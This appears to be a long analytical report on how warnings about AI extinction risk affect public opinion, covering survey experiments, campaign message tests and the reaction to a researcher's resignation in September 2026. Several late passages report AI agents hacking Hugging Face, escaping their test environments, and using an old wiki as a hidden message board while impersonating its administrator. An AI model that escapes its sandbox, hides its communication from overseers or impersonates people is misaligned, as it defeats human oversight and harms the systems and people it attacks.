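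On a seven-point scale, the article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points, and the article on benefits raised them by 0.40. The article on risks increased support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points. It also increased agreement, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications.

The same article also reduced trust in science by 0.22 points. This should worry campaigners, because people who warn about AI often ask the public to believe scientists.

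The real effects may be smaller than these. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this rule couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article to read. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group and only 829 and 877 in the two article groups. If the groups started out equal in size, a large share of the people assigned an article were missing from the final sample, and those who remained were probably more interested in the subject.

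A single-sentence warning has less effect. In the 2021 experiment *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 55% of people who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity" supported developing it, compared with 58% of those who read no such message and 59% of those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems. Pictures of menacing robots from films made no difference.

Reassuring messages can also change opinions, which matters because AI companies can afford to spread them. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effects on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. The 2024 article on AI's benefits,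 however, did not reduce support for federal regulation. Support for regulating one specific problem may be easier to reduce than support for regulating AI in general.

### Arguments, counterarguments and experts

Headlines and articles mix facts, tone and argument. AI Impacts, a research project best known for surveying AI scientists about the future, tried to test the arguments alone in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (September 2024). It asked Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. Each person then read one of eleven arguments and answered again.

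The first round had only 40 participants, who saw counterarguments under each argument. Seven raised their estimate, 12 kept it the same and 21 lowered it, though many of those 21 said they had found the argument fairly compelling. The main round had 500 participants and no counterarguments. In that round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points from about 24%.

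The AI Impacts results are weak evidence that a warning fails as soon as somebody answers it. AI Impacts ran the two versions in separate rounds instead of assigning people to them at random, so the participants may have differed in other ways, and 40 people is a very small sample. AI Impacts calls the whole project small and scrappy.

The most useful result came from a fake argument included among the eleven that AI threatens humanity. It said only that AI might contribute substantially to producing music, yet people rated it the third most compelling. They had no good reason to, so a high score for persuasiveness is poor evidence that people have followed an argument. This matters for campaigners who test their messages by asking whether people find them convincing. However, the music argument ranked third from last at raising people's estimates of the risk.

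The appeal to expert opinion, which campaigners and reporters use constantly, was the least effective argument at raising estimates. A reader of the post offered a plausible explanation, which is that the argument gave 5% as an example of the probability experts put on extinction, and people whose own answer was much higher may have adjusted towards it. If so, the argument failed because the experts it cited were less alarmed than the audience. An Anthropic researcher's estimate of over 10%, which many viewers heard in September 2026, would still be below these participants' average starting estimate.

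*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI meant to benefit society. Scientists disagree about the chance of extinction, so the result is more relevant to claims that nearly all of them could endorse, such as that developers should test models before release.

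### From a paid survey to a news cycle

All three studies by Hoes and Gilardi, and the experiment by Hou and colleagues, relied on people who take surveys for money. Hou and colleagues' participants had a median age of 37, and only 7% said they were over 60, a much smaller share than among American voters. Random assignment still gives a fair estimate of how a message affected the participants, but other people, such as retirees who watch the evening news, might respond differently.

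*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes broader research by the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate social issues. Between 2022 and 2024, the institute combined survey experiments on a nationally representative sample with short interviews and group discussions, including 8,255 people from across the United States in total. Group discussions let people argue with one another about a message, as they would at home.

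Paid participants also have to read the messages. Outside an experiment, many people would scroll past a headline about extinction, and few would choose to read eight pages of warnings and then take a comprehension test. The experiments therefore estimate a message's effect on people who take it in, which is larger than its average effect on everyone who could have seen it.

Repetition could make the effect larger. Coxon's warning reached people repeatedly for weeks, through television, friends and social media, while the participants saw their headlines once. But views may also return to where they were after a few days. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues and AI Impacts all measured views in the same sitting as the message, so their results can't distinguish a lasting change of mind from a passing mood. Questioning the same people a month later would help show whether the change lasted,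 if the researchers kept the control group and questioned it too.

The control groups weren't new to the subject, either. By February 2024 most Americans who follow the news had probably come across the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five more headlines on people already familiar with it. If the warnings of 2023 had already distracted the public from immediate harms, the control group would have been distracted too, and the comparison would not have shown that effect.

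Most of the experiments gave each group one kind of message, but in the news people also hear the other side. AI Impacts' first round is a partial exception, and its participants moved in the opposite direction from those who saw only the argument. A better test would randomly assign people to see a warning, a rebuttal, both or neither.

The last difficulty is that nearly all of these results are answers to survey questions. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their 19 measures. Signing a petition is a little closer to political action, but it is free and takes a few seconds. The results don't show whether someone who moves a quarter of a point up a scale will go on to phone a senator or cancel a subscription.

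## Campaigners' own message tests and audience figures

Campaigners have to choose their words now, even without ideal experiments to guide them. Ben Matthews, who hopes to test messages about AI on some 2,000 Americans, writes in Manifund's *Common Signals* that the people explaining AI to the public mostly work from instinct. He has an interest in saying so because he is raising money for research, but he is probably right, since few groups have published tests. Most existing tests come from people who want a particular message to do well, or from firms whose clients do.

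### Eighteen messages, four at a time

The Seismic Foundation wanted to know which messages would make Americans most likely to do something about AI, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 people online. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

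They used maximum difference scaling, usually called MaxDiff. A person sees four randomly chosen messages, picks the most and least compelling, and then does the same with another four. People who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks, whereas MaxDiff makes them choose.

Each person answered 15 questions and so saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, which means that each of the 18 came up about 60 ÷ 18 = 3.3 times per person. Across the whole sample, each message appeared roughly 3,540 times. A simple way to score a message is:

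score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

If people picked a message as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times, it would score 700 ÷ 3,540, or about 0.2. A message scores zero if people picked it as most compelling and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs did best, those about children came second, and those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk lost more often than they won, and existential risk had the lowest average.

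Each question produces one winner and one loser, however, so a theme could rank last even if all 18 messages increased people's willingness to act. To find out whether the extinction messages made anyone readier to act, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that saw no messages.

The test also recorded only what people picked, without tracking whether they later signed petitions or made phone calls. AI Impacts found with its argument about music that people can call a message compelling even when it barely changes their minds. Seismic's own focus groups raise doubts about whether the winning theme, jobs, would lead to political action. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

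*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a preregistered randomised trial by Social Change Lab in March 2026, which measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act on different AI harms. Extinction reportedly did badly in this trial too, but job loss was reportedly also among the weakest harms at getting people to act.

Each theme had only three messages, so a single message could shift a theme's average. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down its theme's average, which was zero without it. Differently worded extinction messages might have done better or worse. The paper's summary overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest theme across all demographics. In the detailed results, it was worst or second worst for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

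The paper advises talking about everyday harms instead of catastrophe, but its result for weapons of mass destruction doesn't fit that advice well. Few people have experience of such weapons, yet messages about them beat those about inequality and mental health, and did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security raised the scores. People may also find a weapon easier to picture than a loss of control.

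The sponsor's interest is mixed. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction risk seriously, so they would presumably have liked messages about it to do well. But the test also supports the strategy they recommend, and one of them works for Blue State, an agency that is paid to run campaigns. Their plan is to mobilise people over jobs and children, then steer their anger towards rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as safety tests before release and independent audits. They admit that the plan could stall. A parent who joins a campaign because of chatbots might be satisfied and leave once companies add parental controls.

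### Why extinction came last

The paper uses several explanations from psychology. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview, so they would tend to dismiss a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". But stories about a teenager's suicide and messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and Trippenbach and colleagues treat the strong public reaction to the suicide stories as a sign of what works.

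Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. This could explain why people find *AI 2027* unrealistic, since AI systems in that scenario speed up their own development. But it doesn't explain the MaxDiff result well, because a reader doesn't have to extrapolate a curve to understand a short message about extinction.

The self-reference effect, the point about personal relevance that they made about *The Day After*, is more promising, because nearly everyone has had a job or worried about getting one. It fits the children theme less well, because people without children ranked that theme second.

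Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no experimental evidence of these effects for AI in particular. Another explanation is that many people think extinction is unlikely, so they have little reason to sign a petition about it, even if they can think calmly about their own death.

The paper's other evidence is Google Trends data on worldwide searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but hardly moved during Britain's AI summit that November. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in 2023 after news of a Belgian man's death, in 2024 after news of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer's, and in August 2025 after news of 16-year-old Adam Raine's. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the coverage of Raine's death, when they also rose.

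The timing is suggestive, but Google Trends sets the highest point on a chart to 100 and scales everything else to match, so it doesn't show how many people searched, and one big news story can flatten the other lines. Someone frightened by the 2023 statement might have searched for "Hinton" or "will AI kill us", which wouldn't count as a search for "AI extinction". A person who searches for "AI regulation" could be a worried parent, a law student or a lobbyist. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative, and it ends a year before the warnings of September 2026.

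### Present harms, a recent hack, then catastrophe

In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they follow a script, so researchers can see which sentence wins them over and which one loses them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious concluded that one story about AI worked with all four groups:

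1. Start with present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, loss of privacy, and AI making life less human.
2. Move to a recent incident, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.
3. Then raise future dangers, including people causing catastrophe with AI, people using it to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Finish with specific remedies, such as government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch".

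In the July script, Engagious told people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had said they should. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The full story of the Hugging Face hack came out before the August round, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of it. Most participants hadn't heard of the hack, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

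This finding is useful, but its strength is hard to judge. Engagious reports a "sizable" effect without giving scores or the number of participants. The August script also changed in other ways. It included an open admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't think applied to them, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Some of the improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with the hack.

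The summary doesn't name a client either. Engagious' founder tests messages for trade associations and advocacy groups, according to NAR NXT's *Rich Thau*. The summary calls one script "pro-safety" and the other the "opposition". Participants found the opposition's promises about health, food and the economy hard to believe. But the same firm wrote both scripts, and an AI company with a large advertising budget would probably write a more convincing opposition script.

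Engagious and Seismic agree that jobs and children are good topics to start with, but they disagree about whether the public can go on to consider existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with it, whereas participants in Engagious's August test became more willing to consider it within a single session. Both findings can be right, since Seismic showed people isolated messages nine months before the hack and Engagious gave them a longer story with a real event in the middle. If so, people in 2025 didn't engage because the danger seemed made up, not because they couldn't bear to think about death.

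Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films such as *Terminator* make an AI takeover seem like something from a superhero story, but Engagious found that mentioning Hollywood gave people a familiar reference point. Its participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek* on their own.

Participants in Engagious's July research supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea but were more receptive to particular rules, while some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them. A campaigner who only wants people to approve of safety tests might therefore leave out extinction. The remaining reason to mention it would be that it makes people care enough to act, which neither Engagious nor Seismic measured.

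Political parties, by contrast, test messages to win votes. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) summarises survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos and scores each video by how much it increases support for Democrats. Populist videos about AI did better than videos on other topics. The example script warns, without giving a source, that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, and promises a guaranteed new job to anyone who loses theirs. An exaggerated claim can therefore score well if it wins votes. The scores also can't show whether a video makes Republicans less willing to support rules they might otherwise have accepted. Riccardi reports in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028* that the group Tomorrow Together is starting with $1.1 million of similar research.

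### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. The audience asked questions at the end.

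For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That jump overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so the median had to move by 20 points or not at all. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

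The audience was also very unusual before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about companies, gave a median of 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Most people who attend a talk about a book with that title already take the idea seriously.

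There was also selection among those who attended, since only about half of the roughly 180 people provided a matched pair of answers. The 40 who answered only the first survey may have been in a hurry or may have left unconvinced. The 29 people known to have raised their estimates were about a sixth of the audience.

Because the attendees chose to come, their answers are limited evidence about everyone else, but self-selection doesn't explain why some of those answers rose. The talk probably changed some minds. Some people may also have given the answer the speaker would have liked because they had just spent an hour with him, although the survey was anonymous. A comparison group at a talk on another subject would have helped.

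The most interesting result is how much the change depended on what people already knew.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

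Newcomers' answers changed most, which is encouraging for campaigners because most of the public are newcomers. The fall among experts came from only two people changing their answers. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people may have realised during the talk how little they had known and described themselves as less familiar with the subject.

Soares helped write the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he has an obvious interest in showing that his argument persuades people. To their credit, he and Kestin reported the experts' results and discussed why experts might have found the counterarguments stronger. The event shows that an audience can hear the bluntest version of the extinction warning without recoiling in the way terror management theory might predict. But Trippenbach and colleagues had already suggested that people drawn to AI safety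 are unusually able to engage with messages about death, and this audience may have included many such people.

### Counting the minutes people watch

A lecture hall holds a few hundred people, while a successful YouTube video can reach a million, so donors have started asking what that attention costs. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, proposed a way to compare videos. GiveWell is an organisation that ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar, and the authors wanted something similar for AI safety. Their formula is:

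quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length in minutes × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of the audience. It is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence or useful skills. Qf measures how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. Dividing the result by the cost gives a figure per dollar.

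*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it:

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

The film won a $20,000 prize. If it cost that much to make, each dollar bought about 228 minutes of viewing. Applying invented weights of 4 for Qa, 0.5 for Qf and 0.75 for Qm would multiply this by 1.5, giving 342 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good channels produce 150 to 300. The videos appear much cheaper per minute of viewing than a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement, which buys about 7.5 minutes per dollar before any adjustment if it costs $8 million and reaches 120 million people.

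The figures behind the estimates were unreliable. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips about AI on TikTok, pointed out that the first version credited those clips with 18 viewer-minutes per dollar when the real number was about 160. Trazzi also gave them an overall quality weight of 1, ten times the weight Abramovitch and Chen had given. Miles calculated that Abramovitch and Chen had underrated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of more than 12, mainly because they overestimated his funding and left out videos he had made for another channel. Although creators have an interest in scoring well, they also have the data needed to correct such errors. Abramovitch and Chen invited corrections and encouraged donors to put in their own weights.

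Even with perfect data, counting minutes favours long videos. Four million people watching for an hour produce more viewer-minutes than 100 million people watching for two minutes, but a campaigner trying to introduce the public to AI risk might prefer the larger audience. When the commenter Michael Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar instead, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first by a wide margin. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone takes action because of a one-minute clip.

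A more basic objection to that reply is that viewer-minutes don't measure action either. One commenter compared using them to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the cases of malaria it prevents. Trazzi (2025) gives an example in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released a video made solely to get viewers to email their representatives, using a tool built by the campaign group ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A more polished video that ControlAI made with the channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views and, as far as Trazzi could learn from the people involved, produced far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views.

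Trazzi therefore wants to multiply views by the share that lead to a successful action. This is a better measure if emails are the goal, but the comparison between the two videos isn't controlled, because Siliconversations' viewers may already have been more willing to act.

Another approach is to estimate how many people changed their minds. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in the press, said its surveys found that, on average, 22% of people came to see AI as an existential risk after reading or watching its material. From this the group estimated that it had persuaded about 1.8 million people. But the 22% applies only to people who read or watched the material, while the group estimated its total audience mostly from circulation figures, and the founder acknowledged that this audience estimate may be too high.

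Trazzi admits that counting emails can be short-sighted too, since a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. Sending an email also takes little effort, only 17 seconds according to the title of the Siliconversations video, and a representative who receives many of them can probably tell how little effort each one took.

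## What followed the public warnings of 2023 to 2026

Views and emails are easy to count, but they don't show whether a company or government changed its decision, which is what campaigners mostly want. One way to check is to note what the people who issued a warning asked for and then see whether anyone did it. This method identifies refusals well but is worse at proving success, because a company that slows down after a warning may have had other reasons.

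### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

In its open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. If the companies wouldn't agree quickly, governments were supposed to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

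The companies refused, and no government imposed a moratorium. In May, Google said it was already training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. In July, Musk announced his own AI company. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but that is poor evidence of compliance, because he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause.

Amodei explained three years later that he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently as agents or do much deceiving or hacking (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). The letter may have done more to draw public attention. It appeared during the months when Americans' concern about AI rose fastest, though the spread of ChatGPT explains that rise at least as well.

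In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement was easy to sign because it named no company, deadline or measure, but for the same reason nobody can check whether the signatories kept to it.

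The most likely effect of the warnings was that more people could raise AI risk without sounding like cranks. According to Bennett's indexing theory, reporters take outsiders seriously when powerful people are saying similar things. After three company heads compared AI with nuclear war, campaigners who made the same comparison were no longer on the fringe.

### The call for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Trump. The three company heads who had signed the 2023 statement of concern did not sign this call to ban something their companies were trying to build.

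No frontier developer gave up the goal of building superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, gave the usual reason for not stopping, that China would carry on. It pointed out that the head of China's Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

Roussel and colleagues built a mathematical model to answer this objection. In the model, two rival states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both, a figure the researchers based on surveys of AI scientists. The choice depends largely on C, the harm from that catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. Two of the seven researchers have posts at the Future of Life Institute, so they aren't neutral.

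If C is low, both states race. At higher values, both would prefer a joint pause under some conditions, but each fears the other will keep racing, so the outcome depends on trust. If C is high enough, each state does better by pausing, whatever the other does.

A much simpler calculation than theirs shows roughly how large C has to be. Suppose a state is sure to win if it races and gains nothing if it pauses:

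value of racing = 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C

If the risk is 15%, racing becomes a bad bet when C is above about 5.7. Anyone who takes extinction literally would put C far higher. But a leader who thinks the risk is 1% will race unless C is above about 99, and one who thinks the risk is zero will race whatever C is. A warning could therefore affect policy by changing what leaders believe about the risk, even though the people giving it can't force anyone to stop.

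Roussel and colleagues argue that beliefs are moving in this direction, and cite the open letters and several polls. But most of that evidence is about scientists and the public, who don't decide whether a country races to develop advanced AI.

### Company employees ask for a way to slow down

Developers themselves began to discuss slowing down in 2026. In June, Anthropic said that a pause by one company would only change who was in the lead. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said a credible slowdown would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop on the same terms, each with a way to verify that the others had stopped.

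On 28 July employees of the frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. A day later the commentator thezvi counted 1,224 signatories and called the statement the most important open letter in years (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

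Such a list of signatories would have been hard to imagine two years earlier, but their request was modest and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said survival depended on coordinating to slow the race, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

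Critics accused the signatories of virtue signalling, naivety about China, and wanting rules that would protect the biggest companies. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists these complaints along with a better one, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. Anthropic's argument from June partly answers the last complaint, since one company's pause wouldn't stop the others, but it doesn't explain why the companies couldn't start building the verification tools among themselves.

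In early August the US government introduced a voluntary pre-release security review of advanced models, though its details were still unclear in mid-September, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). Officials had probably been planning the review before the letter, since it came so soon afterwards.

### September 2026, day by day

On Tuesday 8 September, six weeks after more than a thousand employees had signed that letter, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X and got far more attention than the letter had. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of ...".

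Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate because they were racing each other, but didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build superintelligence. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ published a long translation of his thread in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, including his proposals. Coxon thought incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had made an agreement between American developers more feasible, but that preventing a global race might take something more drastic, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. He urged researchers who stayed in the industry to demand different conditions.

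On Wednesday Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In a second post he said the risk from existing models was low, and that he was worried about a superintelligence emerging from AI that improves itself.

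Within about a day of the resignation, Coxon had given interviews to NBC, CNN and Fox News. Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026) describes him correcting the most alarming reading of his post. He told CNN that current models could at worst hack something, and NBC that models might become very dangerous in a year, or possibly in two or three. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to.

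Other people on television were less careful to separate present risks from future ones. *Jacob Ward Stuns CNN Anchors with Blunt AI Warning* (Leeman, 2026) describes a CNN segment that same day in which Ward, a journalist, made two presenters nervous by talking about AI creating biological weapons.

The post had more than 115 million views by then, and more than 170 million by late September, so the figure of 25 million in Science and Culture was presumably an early count. Far fewer people will have read the post, because X can count the same person more than once and a view may mean only that the post appeared on a screen.

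Politicians reacted almost as fast. By Wednesday the Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna had called for a special session on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders had said he would pursue a pause, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. Sanders already supported restrictions on AI. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* is dated 3 September, five days before Coxon's post.

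On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies increase their models' capabilities more slowly and use the time to work on safety. According to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He also promised that, regardless of what other companies did, Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training.

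Altman agreed within hours and promised the same access at OpenAI. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded, saying the direction was correct but the "details need working through". The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted that competition authorities might not allow rivals to coordinate their pace.

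The essay came four days after Coxon's post, and the publicity probably affected its timing, but Coxon is less likely to have changed Amodei's mind. Amodei had signed the July letter, and the two main reasons he gave in September were AI's ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face incident. Altman wrote that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. However, executives may leave bad press out when they list their reasons. Dated drafts of the essay would help settle the question.

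Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Amodei rejected this in his essay, writing that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He offered slower progress and outside evaluators instead. Others can at least check the promise of outside evaluators, and campaigners need checkable promises for accountability politics.

Federal leaders were less receptive. Over the weekend House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that a moratorium or a rushed emergency session would let China win, and he wanted companies to police safety themselves. Trump had already blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On Monday the 14th he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

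On 15 September, nearly 300 people attended the Future of Life Institute's all-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) describes speeches by both men to an audience that included actors, clergy and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon said "we're not doomers" and wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories. The two men agreed more on whom they opposed than on what to do, since expelling Chinese nationals would make Sanders's treaty harder to negotiate.

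The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes*. Sanders had also arranged for Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the researcher Ajeya Cotra to brief senators of both parties privately that day.

Attention had not disappeared nearly four weeks after Coxon's post, when he appeared on *The Daily Show* on 5 October. That is longer than most news about AI lasts, but too short to tell whether Downs's cycle applies.

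### Protest and the older groups

Very little of this took the form of street protest. The March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office drew a couple of hundred people at most, fewer than the September assembly. By comparison, about a million people attended a rally for nuclear disarmament in New York in June 1982. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter of the group Stop AI began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, and Michaël Trazzi, who makes the TikTok clips, began another outside Google DeepMind in London. Both companies continued to build more capable models.

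These protests have drawn small crowds, and there is little evidence about what they achieve. Attendance estimates mostly come from reporters or organisers, and there seems to be no systematic study of who takes part or of what companies do afterwards. Protesters may influence employees who walk past them on the way to work, but nobody has published more than anecdotes about this. The protesters' motives vary, from fear of extinction to fear of a crash in AI shares.

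Older organisations have an advantage because they can campaign against data centres, which voters can see. In December 2025 the environmental group Food & Water Watch led more than 230 organisations in asking Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, mainly because of their effects on electricity bills, water and the climate. Congress did not impose one. Such a moratorium would slow the development of advanced AI even if its supporters had never considered superintelligence. Unlike PauseAI, local opponents also have access to planning authorities that can refuse a permit.

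### Why this warning spread

Fortune (2026) wrote that more senior people had made Coxon's argument at least four times since 2023. So neither the argument nor Coxon's being an insider is enough to explain the reaction. Hinton was far more eminent when he left Google in 2023. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned with a letter warning of "a whole series of interconnected crises", but, according to NE Herald's *World in peril* (2026), the debate that followed was in the tech community. Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, left shortly before Coxon and complained that companies were underinvesting in safety, but neither his departure nor Sharma's led to a Senate briefing.

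Coxon was in some ways a better messenger than either. His post was blunt and easy to quote, while Mrinank Sharma's letter referred to the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford. Coxon also left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which made it harder to accuse him of talking up the company, though he still held shares in OpenAI. A company can usually dismiss a former employee's alarm as a misunderstanding or a grudge, but that became almost impossible after Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon.

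Recent incidents probably made the warning more believable. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counted three major cases of agents escaping their test environments. In one, which had become public only a few days earlier, OpenAI's agents had used an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonated its administrator. Coxon cited the Hugging Face attack in his post and used it on CNN to explain how later systems could cause extreme harm. If Narayanan and Kapoor's impression is right, the hacks had produced few headlines by themselves, but Coxon's resignation gave reporters someone to interview about them.

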